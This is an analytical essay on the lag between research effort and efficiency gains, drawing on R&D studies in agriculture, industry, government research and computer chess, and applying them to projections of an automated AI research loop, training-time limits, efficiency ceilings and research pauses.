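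Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1986), in *Patents and R&D*, looked for a lag between research spending and patents at US manufacturing firms in the 1970s. They had many firms but only a few years of data for each, so they had to make assumptions about earlier spending. They tried assuming that the influence of the unobserved years declines geometrically, and then that past spending itself follows a simple statistical process. Neither approach produced strong evidence of a long lag, and most of the effect came in the first year or two. This is weaker support for a short lag than it seems, because they also found that their sample, though large, contained little information on the question. A firm can also apply for a patent long before it sells a product, so the lag from research to patents can be much shorter than the lag from research to sales.

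Research at universities takes longer to reach the market. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms about products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. About 11 per cent of the new products would have been substantially delayed, if developed at all, without recent academic research. For products and processes that depended on academic research in this way, the mean time from the academic finding to the first commercial use was 7.0 years. Averages by industry ranged from 4.2 years in instruments to 9.8 in metals, and the average was also 7.0 in information processing, the industry closest to AI.

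Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before each innovation, so no lag could be longer than that. When an innovation needed several findings, he measured the lag from the last one. Both choices lower the mean lag. The cut-off may not matter much, though, because an earlier study of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no such limit and found an average lag of 7.2 years.

Agriculture has the longest lags. Alston and colleagues summarise a study that related farm productivity in 48 US states from 1949 to 2002 to public research spending since 1890. The preferred gamma weights extend over 50 years and peak in year 24, with most of the effect over by year 35. The history of individual crops helps explain these long lags. Breeding a new wheat variety takes 5 to 10 years, farmers take about as long to adopt it, and its descendants can remain in use for decades. Wang, Alston and Pardey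 (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, compared the main lag models on long-run data for US farming. They again preferred a 50-year gamma lag and rejected the models commonly used in industrial studies and in research on economic growth.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) has the cleanest design and is one of the most recent studies. It uses changes in the research budgets of five US government agencies rather than relying on trends. Fieldhouse and Mertens identified 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 from budget documents, speeches and committee reports, and excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after the remaining changes. After an increase in non-defence budgets, productivity does not change significantly for several years. It then rises slowly, and by year 15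 it is about 0.2 per cent higher for each one per cent added to the government's stock of research. The Dallas Fed, in its summary, puts the start of the significant rise at about eight years.

Part of that delay comes before the research, because it is measured from when Congress approves the money. Agencies spend the money gradually, so the research stock takes 8 to 10 years to peak. For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens find little evidence of lasting productivity gains within 15 years. They cannot tell whether there are no such gains or whether the gains take longer to appear.

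### What carries over to AI

Lags are probably shorter in AI. Researchers can test a new optimiser without waiting for a harvest, and companies can use it without building a factory. The long agricultural lag also includes the years a new variety takes to spread from farm to farm. Efficiency data for AI usually track the best models, so a method counts in full as soon as one leading laboratory has used it. Wider adoption therefore doesn't affect A, although it still matters for the effect of AI on the economy. Mansfield's seven years also include the time research takes to move from a university to a firm, whereas researchers at a leading AI laboratory already work for the company that will use their results.

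The 1.2-year lag for electronics is therefore probably the best comparison from another field, but it describes projects that a firm started with a product in mind. AI research also includes more basic work, for which a lag of several years would not be unusual. Mansfield's figure for information processing is a reason not to assume that computing research always produces results quickly.

The time each cycle takes also limits AI research, as the growing season limits crop breeding. Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat in Mexico, cut the time to develop a variety from about ten years to about five by growing two generations a year at two sites. He was limited by the number of cycles he could complete rather than by the number of ideas. A laboratory that trains a large model once or twice a year is limited in the same way, and longer training runs reduce the number of cycles further. Physical capital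 still adds to the lag too, since some methods show their full benefit only on computers that companies have yet to build. Alston and colleagues note that regulatory approval added several years to the development of genetically engineered crops. Laboratories held back some models in 2026, which suggests that safety reviews could lengthen AI lags in a similar way, though so far by months.

The same statistical warnings largely apply to AI. AI effort has a much steeper trend than farm research, so unrestricted weights would be at least as unstable. Cutting the lag off too early is also risky. If effort from three years ago still matters but the analyst allows for only two years of delay, the regression attributes its effect to more recent effort, which is correlated with it. Alston and colleagues suspect this is why agricultural studies with shorter lags have tended to report higher returns.

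Even a good dataset may not settle the shape of the lag. The state-level study had more than a century of spending data, but the lag peaked at year 24 when its researchers used the logarithms of the variables and at year 13 when they used the levels. They preferred the logarithmic version because it fitted better and agreed more closely with what they expected.

AI researchers have one advantage, which is that their efficiency data since 2019 cover several lags of one or two years, while farm productivity data from 1949 to 2002 cover barely one full lag of 50 years. But the agricultural researchers could use public records to compare 48 states with different spending histories. There are few leading AI laboratories, they have mostly expanded at the same time, and they publish little about how much research they do.

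## Estimating the returns when the lag is unknown

Because the data provide so little information about the lag, the practical approach is to estimate r under every plausible lag and see how much the estimate changes. Agricultural economists have long used similar methods. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* builds on an earlier grid search over research lags, and Healthcare Economist describes choosing the two parameters of a gamma lag to minimise the squared errors. For AI it seems wiser to keep all the fits, because the best one may be barely better than the rest.

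### The procedure, in order

The first step is to correct the dates of the effort and efficiency data, because the fitted lag would otherwise include the errors in those dates. Andersen makes the related point that, in farm research, any measurement error in the stock of past research biases the estimated effect of research on productivity.

The next step is to choose a lag shape with one or two parameters, such as a gap followed by geometric weights. The mean lag then needs a prior, which states how probable each value is before anyone looks at the efficiency data. For pretraining methods, with gains dated to release, the adoption histories would support something like a median of 12 months, with 90 per cent of the probability between 6 and 24. The upper tail should be longer, because the histories miss slow ideas that have yet to succeed. Erdil and colleagues warn against building a prior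 from the same data that will later update it, so the prior should rest on dated documents rather than on a chart of when efficiency jumped.

The analyst then fits the integrated law of motion at each lag on a grid, such as every three months from 3 to 30. The equation uses effective effort under the assumed lag, E(t), in place of I(t) and includes a noise term. Maximum likelihood estimation gives the θ, λ and β that make the observed gains most probable. Erdil and colleagues compare two noise assumptions that differ only in whether all research at a given moment is subject to the same random shock, and they report that the choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

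The analyst compares lags by the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in *nats*. A model that is one nat better makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. A common rule for a 95 per cent interval is to include every lag within 1.92 nats of the best one. An analyst with a prior can instead weight each lag by its prior probability times its likelihood. If all the lags fit about equally well, the result will be about the same as the prior, and the analyst should say so in the write-up.

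When the lag is unknown, picking the one that gives a significant result is a bad solution. *International R&D Spillovers and other Unobserved Common Spillovers and Shocks* (2015) fitted yearly country data with one, two and three lags. Domestic research had a significant effect only with two lags, and only at the 10 per cent level. The paper suggests that short data series may explain the insignificant results at one and three lags. That is plausible, but short series could equally explain the significant result at two.

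The result to report is a range for r across the lags that have not been ruled out, with the usual statistical interval at each lag. This range leaves out the uncertainty from other choices in the analysis. Wang and colleagues favor the same 50-year gamma lag in two versions of their comparison of farm research lags, but they estimate the elasticity of productivity with respect to research at 0.28 in the earlier version and 0.21 in the published one.

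A carefully chosen lag also helps little if the efficiency series is badly off. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the efficiency returns to AI research at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, using a law of motion in which research acts immediately. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration than all the other inputs combined.

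### What a common trend does to the fit

US productivity is a good place to see the procedure fail, because its correlation of 0.974 with research leaves so few of the 67 yearly values useful for separating λ from β. The rule of thumb behind that count, for a correlation of ρ, is

effective observations = n × (1 − ρ²)

Here that gives 67 × (1 − 0.949), or about 3.4. The other 60-odd years mostly repeat that both series went up.

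The estimates of λ and β are imprecise, at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Erdil and colleagues also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data (a *bootstrap*), and λ came out negative in six of them. The estimate of r is about 0.25, with a standard error of 17.4 across all 100 resamples and 0.056 without the six negative cases. So r is fairly well determined if we assume that research raises productivity, but the data support that assumption only weakly, with a p-value of 0.13 against the hypothesis that λ is zero.

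The lag must be estimated from the same few deviations from trend as the returns. Including it raises the minimum number of dated efficiency measurements from four to five, or to six if the lag has two parameters. Sixty-seven dates are well above that minimum, but their effective number is below it.

The p-value also implies that these data cannot show that a lag of 5 years, or even 50, fits significantly worse than a lag of zero. The p-value corresponds to a difference of about 1.15 nats between the models with and without research effort. At any assumed lag, the fit can set λ to zero and ignore effort, so it can be at most 1.15 nats worse than the fit with a lag of zero. That is within the 1.92 limit. A search might still find a lag that fits better than zero.

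AI data are probably no better. Six years of monthly figures with a correlation of 0.99 would be worth about 1.4 observations by the same rule. AI data also include a third trending series, compute. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r come from a period when compute was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from compute.

### The computer-chess study

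Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is the exception. Its developers test it constantly and publish the results, which gave Erdil and colleagues 255 efficiency observations over roughly a decade, or about one every two weeks.

They calculated efficiency from Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. The Stockfish project publishes how much stronger an engine gets with more computing time, so a rating gain of ΔE can be converted into an efficiency gain of e^(ΔE/143). A gain of about 99 points therefore doubles A. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed platform that tests changes developers propose. This series records experiments by the day they finished, which makes it better than any public series for an AI laboratory.

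| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| β (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| λ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| r (standard error) | 0.25 (0.06) if λ is positive | 0.825 (0.15) |
| Growth-ratio estimate of r | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for no effect of effort | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The exponent estimates are much more precise for Stockfish because the number of tests went up and down while efficiency kept rising, so the two series are far less correlated. The estimate of r is just under 1, but its standard error is 0.15, so r could be above 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for computer vision and the other fields with a single data point.

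The growth ratio of 2.4 is the annual growth in efficiency, 55 per cent, divided by the annual growth in the number of tests, 23 per cent. The gradual response of efficiency growth to effort can account for the gap between this ratio and the fitted r, without a pipeline lag. With λ at 0.392 and effort growing at 23 per cent a year, efficiency growth takes nearly eight years to get halfway to its steady rate, and the data cover little more than that. The fitted exponents imply a steady rate of about 19 per cent a year. Stockfish's efficiency was still growing much faster than that, so the ratio of growth rates is a poor estimate of r.

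The neural-network jump of 2020 dominates the efficiency series. Normally distributed noise would make such a jump practically impossible, so the model allows for rare large gains. Even then, few simulated histories contain a similar jump.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the observations and used it to predict the rest. It beat a version with λ fixed at zero by 2.79 nats, which means it gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the other version did. They call this a slight advantage. They chose the 80 per cent cut so that the 2020 jump fell in the data used for fitting. If it had fallen in the later data, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version happened to allow for larger surprises.

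### Looking for a lag in the chess data

The Stockfish model matches the tests run between two efficiency measurements with the gain over the same period. This may be nearly right for tests, since a change that passes can go into the engine soon afterwards. But the model leaves out the time developers spend on an idea before submitting it, as well as work done elsewhere. For example, the neural-network method behind the biggest gain in the series came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess), which had used it since 2018. Any count of Stockfish tests therefore misses at least two years of the method's history.

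Testing for a lag would take only a small change to the model. For a gain between dates t₁ and t₂ and a lag of L, the analyst would integrate effort from t₁ − L to t₂ − L, and would refit the model for each L from zero to perhaps a year, in steps of two weeks. Frequent data help most here, because yearly figures could not distinguish a lag of one month from a lag of four.

The result might still be vague. A p-value of 0.004 means that adding effort with no lag improves the model's fit by about 4.1 nats, so a wrong lag can fit at most 4.1 nats worse than no lag. If no lag is in fact the best fit, the 1.92 rule excludes another lag only when it removes almost half of that improvement. A six-month lag might do that, but a three-week lag almost certainly would not, because a busy month of testing overlaps heavily with the same month shifted by three weeks.

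### Checking an estimated lag

Suppose the procedure does favour one lag. Several cheap checks can show whether to believe it.

Effort that came after a gain cannot have caused it, so the analyst can test the equation by adding effort from, say, six months later. If the later effort helps to predict the gain, either success attracts effort or the dates are wrong. Author counts would fail this test simply because papers appear months after the work. The test works only on deviations from trend. If effort follows a smooth trend, the test is nearly useless, because next year's effort looks just like this year's multiplied by a constant.

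Another check is to simulate data with a known lag and see whether the method recovers it. This simulation uses the earlier example of a field whose effort growth steps up from 0.7 to 1.1 a year, with λ and β both set to 0.5 and a true lag of one year. The simulated data have no noise. The table gives least-squares fits to the yearly changes in ln(growth of A), using the last balanced year and the six years after the step.

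| Assumed lag | λ | β | r | Typical error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| One year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two years | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

Without noise, the method finds the right lag, and the wrong lags give very different values of r. But the wrong lags leave only small errors in the fit. If each measured growth rate is off by about 10 per cent, and the errors in the yearly changes are treated as independent, the log-likelihood for a one-year lag is only half a nat higher than for no lag. To reach a difference of 1.92 nats, the growth rates would have to be accurate to about 5 per cent. Published estimates of AI efficiency growth range from threefold to tenfold a year, so they are far from accurate enough. An analyst should run this simulation with realistic noise before using the real data, because if the method cannot recover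 a known lag from simulated data, its estimate from real data means very little.

The last check is to remove the largest jump and refit. A single jump will line up with some earlier burst of effort at some lag, whether or not the two are related. For Stockfish, this means dropping the 2020 interval but keeping the higher level of efficiency afterwards. If the preferred lag then moves from three months to nine, the three-month estimate depended on that one jump. The same applies to AI series that depend on two or three big releases.

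### Changes in effort that might reveal the lag

Steady growth in research effort hides the lag, so the best evidence would come from a sudden change in effort with a known date. The change must be large compared with the noise and have a cause unrelated to how promising the research looked.

The pauses of 2026 have clear dates, but most were too short to have a visible effect on measured efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 4 per cent in two weeks. Losing that gain would not show in a series that changes only when new models are released. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining changes the lag but leaves much of the research effort unchanged.

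Export controls are more promising. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the timing did not depend on the progress of any Chinese laboratory. One could estimate the lag from when efficiency growth in China fell behind that of laboratories elsewhere. But some Chinese companies already had large stocks of chips, and for another year they could buy versions modified to comply with the rules, so the shock to research effort was gradual. A delayed chip delivery or a data centre failure would provide a cleaner test if laboratories disclosed such events.

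The main objection to this approach is that most large changes in effort are decisions, and laboratories expand when they expect progress. Suppose a company gets an excellent result from a small experiment in January. It uses the result to raise money in March, doubles its research compute, and releases a much more efficient model in December. The data would show an increase in effort followed by a gain nine months later, even if the January result would have led to the same model without the extra compute. Checking whether later effort appears to affect earlier gains would not catch this, because the effort came before the gain.

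Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the laboratories' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so the problem is likely to be severe. Another example is the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI. The rise was sudden, but it probably happened because the models had already become more useful.

Economists usually deal with this by finding an *instrument*, something that affects progress only through its effect on effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but found none convincing. They add that instruments tend to make estimates noisier, which is a serious problem with AI data.

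A laboratory could avoid the problem by running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, to learn how far one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. If the laboratory also recorded when each team's gains arrived, the same experiment would measure the part of the lag between effort and a tested method, but not the wait for a training run.

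### Records that laboratories could publish

Much of the difficulty would disappear if laboratories published dates. Cunningham and colleagues list many kinds of data they would like to see, but nearly all of them are amounts, including training compute for models since 2024, research staff by seniority, and spending on experiments over time. The most useful addition for estimating the lag would be a short, dated record of each method a laboratory tries.

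| Date to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| First written proposal of the idea | When the research effort began |
| First test | How long ideas wait for people or chips |
| Adoption in a training recipe | How long testing at larger scale takes |
| Start of the main training run | How long a finished method waits for the next model |

Laboratories already have most of these dates in their code repositories and experiment logs. A list of numbered entries, accurate to the month and published a year late, would be enough, so they would not need to reveal the methods. Adding the compute used at each stage would help, because the delay in the law of motion is measured from the average unit of effort rather than the first day of work.

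The list has to include ideas that the laboratory dropped or has not yet used. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* shows how to use such cases. It studies firms that received orders from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and estimates their *hazard* of patenting, which is the chance that a firm files a patent in the next period if it has not done so yet. A firm without a patent is still informative, because its lag is at least as long as the wait so far. The same technique, applied to AI methods, would remove much of the bias towards fast successes in published histories.

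A small set of records would be enough to estimate the mean lag. If the delays have a standard deviation of eight months across methods, a sample of 50 methods would give the mean to within about two months.

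## Projecting an automated research loop with delays

Research effort used to grow because companies hired people and bought chips, so an unknown lag mainly made it hard to match gains with the effort behind them. Once AI systems do the research, effort depends on how efficient those systems are. The lag then determines how soon one improvement can help produce the next, so it affects progress itself as well as the estimate of r.

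### The loop with a delay

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The research behind today's gains took place L years ago, and the systems that did it had the efficiency of that time, A(t − L). If effort is proportional to that efficiency, the law of motion becomes

growth of A = θ × A(t)^(−β) × A(t − L)^λ

where θ now includes the stock of chips. The lag in this equation ends when an improved system starts doing research inside the laboratory, which can be well before its public release.

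With no lag and r above 1, the solution is

A(t) = A(0) × [1 − (λ − β) × g × t]^(−1/(λ − β))

where g is the growth rate at the start. The bracket reaches zero after 1/((λ − β) × g) years, and A is then infinite.

Any fixed lag removes this result, however short the lag is. Multiplying both sides of the delayed equation by β × A(t)^β gives

rate of change of A(t)^β = βθ × A(t − L)^λ

The right side contains only efficiency levels that are at least L years old. With a lag of three months, the gains of the first three months depend entirely on systems from before the start, whose efficiency was finite. Adding up a finite rate over three months gives a finite result. The gains of the next three months depend on the values just calculated, so they are finite too, and the same reasoning applies to each later interval. Every date lies a finite number of intervals from the start, so A is finite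 at every date, though it can be enormous.

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches the same conclusion for any process that improves in rounds of fixed length, because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite time, however much each one adds. He therefore distinguishes growth that is merely faster than exponential from growth that approaches infinity at a particular date. Most economic models of the question treat them as the same.

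The lag does not move the threshold. If r is exactly 1, efficiency still grows at a constant rate g, which now has to satisfy

g = θ × e^(−λgL)

With λ and β both at 1 and θ at 8.8, a three-month lag lowers this rate from 8.8 to about 3.6 a year. Efficiency then rises 36-fold a year instead of more than 6,000-fold, but growth stays steady in both cases. With or without a lag, growth eventually accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

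How fast is the acceleration? When A rises steeply, nearly all of A(t)^β comes from recent gains, so it is roughly proportional to A(t − L)^λ. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

ln A(t) ≈ r × ln A(t − L)

apart from a term that changes much more slowly. The logarithm of efficiency therefore multiplies by about r in each lag period. If r is 1.2, a system that has gained ten orders of magnitude gains roughly two more during the next lag, whether that lag is a week or a year.

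### A numerical illustration

If λ = 1.2 and β = 1, then r is 1.2. If automation starts the loop at eight times the growth rate that triples efficiency each year, the initial rate is 8 × ln 3, or about 8.8 per year. With no lag, efficiency becomes infinite after 1/(0.2 × 8.8), or about 0.57 years.

With a lag, the calculation also needs an assumption about the systems in use at the start. The table assumes they have an efficiency of 1 and that the laboratory has nothing better until the loop's first gains arrive, one lag later. Because β is 1, efficiency rises in a straight line until then. With a three-month lag, it reaches 3.2 by the end of the third month. The rest of the table comes from integrating the equation numerically, one lag period at a time.

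| Lag | Efficiency after one year | Efficiency after two years | Growth rate after one year | Growth rate after two years | Months to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite after 0.57 years | n/a | n/a | n/a | 6.4 |
| 1 month | 4,900 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 13.4 | 62 | 16 |
| 3 months | 84 | 48,500 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 28 |
| 6 months | 23 | 660 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 43 |

If efficiency kept tripling each year, it would reach 3 after one year and 9 after two, so even the six-month lag leaves a large speed-up. But a constant growth rate of 8.8 would give 6,561 after one year, and none of the lagged cases reaches that.

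The reason is an initial slump in growth. Progress gets harder as soon as efficiency rises, while the systems doing the research stay the same until the first lag has passed. With a three-month lag, the growth rate drops from 8.8 to 2.7 in the first three months. It then climbs, but after two years it is still slightly below its starting value. The example probably exaggerates this slump, because a real laboratory would already have better systems in its pipeline when the loop began.

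The projections for different lags also diverge over time. After one year, the projection with a one-month lag is about 60 times the projection with a three-month lag, and after two years it is about a trillion times as large. Forecasts from this equation are therefore nearly useless beyond the first year or so unless the lag is known to within a few weeks.

### A ceiling on efficiency

The equation produces an efficiency gain of 6 × 10¹⁶, but this figure is little guide to any real laboratory, because there is a limit to how efficiently a given stock of chips can be used. In Forethought's 2025 simulation of a software intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that this limit is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Forethought says the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

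The simplest way to add a ceiling is to run the equation until A reaches it and then stop. With no lag, the loop reaches a ceiling at 6 orders of magnitude after 6.4 months and one at 16 orders 13 days later, so the height of the ceiling hardly affects the timing. With a one-month lag, the loop reaches the higher ceiling nearly eight months after the lower one.

A real ceiling would probably slow progress before stopping it. In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. A ceiling at 6 orders of magnitude therefore ends the acceleration after a tenfold gain, and one at 16 orders ends it after a gain of about 460-fold. Progress then continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. There is no direct evidence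 that r falls this way. If it stayed near 1.2 until just below the ceiling, the acceleration would last far longer.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that if there is a hard limit on what the models can do, efficiency can keep accelerating while capability does not.

### Amplification per development cycle

The clearest treatment of the delay is a model from September 2026. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next development cycle. The answer depends on a single ratio:

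R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. The factor χ (chi), between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit remaining after evaluation, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R_AI is above 1, a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle, and if R_AI is below 1, the improvement fades.

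Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the cost saved on a fixed set of tasks. If that logarithm is ln A, and χ, a and σ are constant, his equation is the delayed loop equation with λ = χ × a and β = σ. R_AI is then the same quantity as r.

Burtsev proves that the threshold stays at 1 for any delay. He also finds a limit on the speed of the amplification. However fast research proceeds, a small improvement cannot grow at a rate above

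ln(R_AI) / delay

With R_AI at 1.2, the growth rate of efficiency can rise by at most 20 per cent per cycle. Over a year, it can therefore rise by a factor of at most 8.9 with a one-month delay, 2.1 with three months and 1.4 with six. The numerical illustration stays within these limits, with the growth rate rising by factors of about 4.6, 1.6 and 1.35 between the first and second year. In this model, more chips or researchers speed up progress, but they cannot make it accelerate faster once the delay is the limiting factor.

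Burtsev's scenarios assume a half-year delay, which is plausible but not measured. They also assume that progress gets harder as capability approaches a fixed frontier, so R_AI eventually falls below 1 in every scenario. The scenario without feedback assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level competence across many tasks) arrives in 2050, and superintelligence follows 72 years later. In the second-weakest scenario, R_AI peaks at only about 1.06 and drops below 1 well before AGI. AGI still arrives 11 years sooner than without feedback, and superintelligence follows 12 years later instead of 72, because the gains from the brief period of amplification remain.

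In the strongest scenario, that gap is 0.45 years, which is shorter than the delay. Pre-AGI systems therefore did all the AI research that carries the system from AGI to superintelligence. Whether this is realistic depends mostly on a, which no one has measured. Burtsev chose its values to produce different kinds of behaviour and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

The model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. The group as a whole can have an R_AI above 1 even if each laboratory's is below 1, because an improvement at one laboratory raises productivity at another and some of the benefit returns to the first. This loop has a longer delay than one inside a single company because results take time to pass between laboratories. Burtsev assumes a delay of 0.3 years for closed laboratories and one year for competing blocs of countries. The scenarios also differ in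 effort and in how much the participants share, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the delay.

### Which delays automation could shorten

The projection so far uses a fixed lag, but AI systems that do research could also shorten each round. The time saved would depend on the stage.

The time spent on *thinking and coding* would shrink most. Forethought's simulation starts with AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. At that speed, 40 hours of thought would take 80 minutes.

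*Experiments* are harder to speed up, because many more researchers would share the same chips. More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI could stop failing runs early or design smaller ones. But an experiment that has to be large still occupies the cluster for days or weeks.

Laboratories can choose to shorten training runs. The formula for the best run length, which gave 8.6 months at recent rates, gives about six weeks at a growth rate of 8.8 a year with no hardware progress.

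*Safety tests* are partly a matter of choice. More AI labour could run more tests at once, but a fixed waiting period stays the same length however capable the testers are. Under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, the lag for much more capable models could not fall below two or three months. In the illustration, the millionfold gain takes 28 months with a three-month lag, compared with 16 months with a one-month lag.

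*Public release* is not part of the loop, so a long gap before release doesn't slow the loop, though it does make it harder to see from outside.

Some improvements need no new training run. AI can rewrite the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work, and Ord notes that each round of these changes can take seconds. But he expects these short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Each round of improvements to pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The effective lag therefore depends on which kind of improvement contributes most of the gain.

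### Whether training time would stop the acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats training time as one of the two main obstacles to a self-sustaining acceleration. If every new generation of AI needs months of training, progress might stall even with r above 1. Eth and Davidson argue that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. They conclude that training time would probably delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

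Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates the delay. Its central assumption is that, ignoring training, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. (In the no-lag equation this number is 1/(λ − β), so the values in the illustration also give five.) To double the overall pace, a laboratory must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling of efficiency, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

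The note also simulates a lab that automates research suddenly, before it has shortened its training runs. The lab spends half its compute on finding better methods and half on continually training its AI. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
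|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here training makes the process two to three and a half times as long, an increase of far more than 20 per cent. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs at the start. If automation arrives gradually, laboratories will already have shortened their runs by the time progress is ten times as fast, but if it arrives suddenly, they start after a long run, and improved methods take months to outweigh it.

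Both calculations allow infinite growth because neither includes a minimum delay. In the simulation, every improvement in methods immediately makes the next hour of training more effective. The first calculation assumes that laboratories can keep halving the length of a training run, which requires spreading the work over more and more chips in parallel. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if laboratories cannot keep shortening runs this way.

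Ord's analysis shows that the outcome depends heavily on how quickly runs shorten. Eth and Davidson write that runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat faster than the last, but that condition is too weak. Runs of 60, 45, 37.5, 33.75 days and so on keep getting shorter but never fall below 30. Runs of 60, 30, 20, 15 days and so on do approach zero, but their total length is unlimited. Rounds must shrink faster than that for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. For example, if a loop started at three months and became 10 per cent shorter each time, all its rounds together would take 30 months.

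Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the time per round arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress starts at today's pace, accelerates while the rounds get shorter, settles into much faster exponential growth once they reach their minimum length, and then levels off at some limit. This trajectory assumes that each round improves the system by a constant proportion. If r stays above 1, the delayed loop equation instead gives growth that keeps accelerating even after the rounds stop getting shorter.

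The difference between infinite growth and very fast growth may not matter much in practice, since a ceiling would limit both. The minimum delay matters more because it determines whether the period of fast growth takes weeks or years. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

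### Limits from compute and from people

The other main objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is limited compute. Existing estimates of r come from a period when the stock of chips was growing, which may have let researchers collect the easiest discoveries at each new scale. They could no longer do this with a fixed stock. For this reason, Forethought's report lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. The lower range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so compute limits, unlike a fixed lag, could turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

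Eth and Davidson see several ways around the shortage. Laboratories could run small experiments and extrapolate, or work on methods such as prompting that need little compute. Researchers interviewed for another forecast, AI 2027, gave this view some support, estimating that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress about 40 per cent more slowly. But none of them had experienced that situation, and people who work with plenty of chips may underestimate how much they rely on them.

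Forethought's later simulation already includes a large penalty for scarce compute. Its automated researchers supply 900 times as much labour as the humans they replace, yet software progress speeds up only 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. This range is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ran from 2- to 20-fold. With this range and a median r of 1.2, the simulation gives a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

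Two assumptions make these results faster than those in the illustration. The simulation assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, a 16-fold gain each year rather than a tripling. The basic version also applies better software to research immediately. In a variant that uses some of the gains to shorten training runs, the probabilities stay broadly the same.

The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the process to understand what the systems are doing, check their safety or assess legal risks. Burtsev's factor χ is one way to include such friction. If human reviewers can approve only a certain number of changes a week, a tenfold rise in proposed improvements will create a backlog. A smaller share of the benefit then gets through, which lowers R_AI, and each improvement waits longer for approval. Both effects can slow the loop, but only the fall in R_AI affects whether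 the acceleration sustains itself.

### Pauses and slowdowns

Because of the lag, efficiency keeps rising for a time after research stops. Suppose the laboratory in the illustration, with its three-month lag, halts all research after one year but goes on training and deploying models with the methods it already has. Efficiency is 84 at the halt. Over the next three months it rises to 317, almost four times as high, exactly as it would have without the halt, because those gains come from research already done. Progress then ends. With a six-month lag, efficiency would rise almost fivefold after the halt, from 23 to 112.

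A research pause also delays progress by less than its own length. If the laboratory resumes after six months, its AI has an efficiency of 317 rather than 84, so the new research starts with better systems. By the end of the second year, the laboratory is about five months behind its original path.

Pausing training or deployment stops gains sooner than pausing research does, but if small-scale research continues, the first model after the pause may show an unusually large jump. A policy to limit how capable AI becomes by a certain date would therefore have to cover training as well as research, or start at least one lag earlier.

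Freezing the stock of chips would have an even weaker immediate effect. In one example in Forethought's report, automation has already cut the doubling time of software to one month, compute no longer grows and r is only 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

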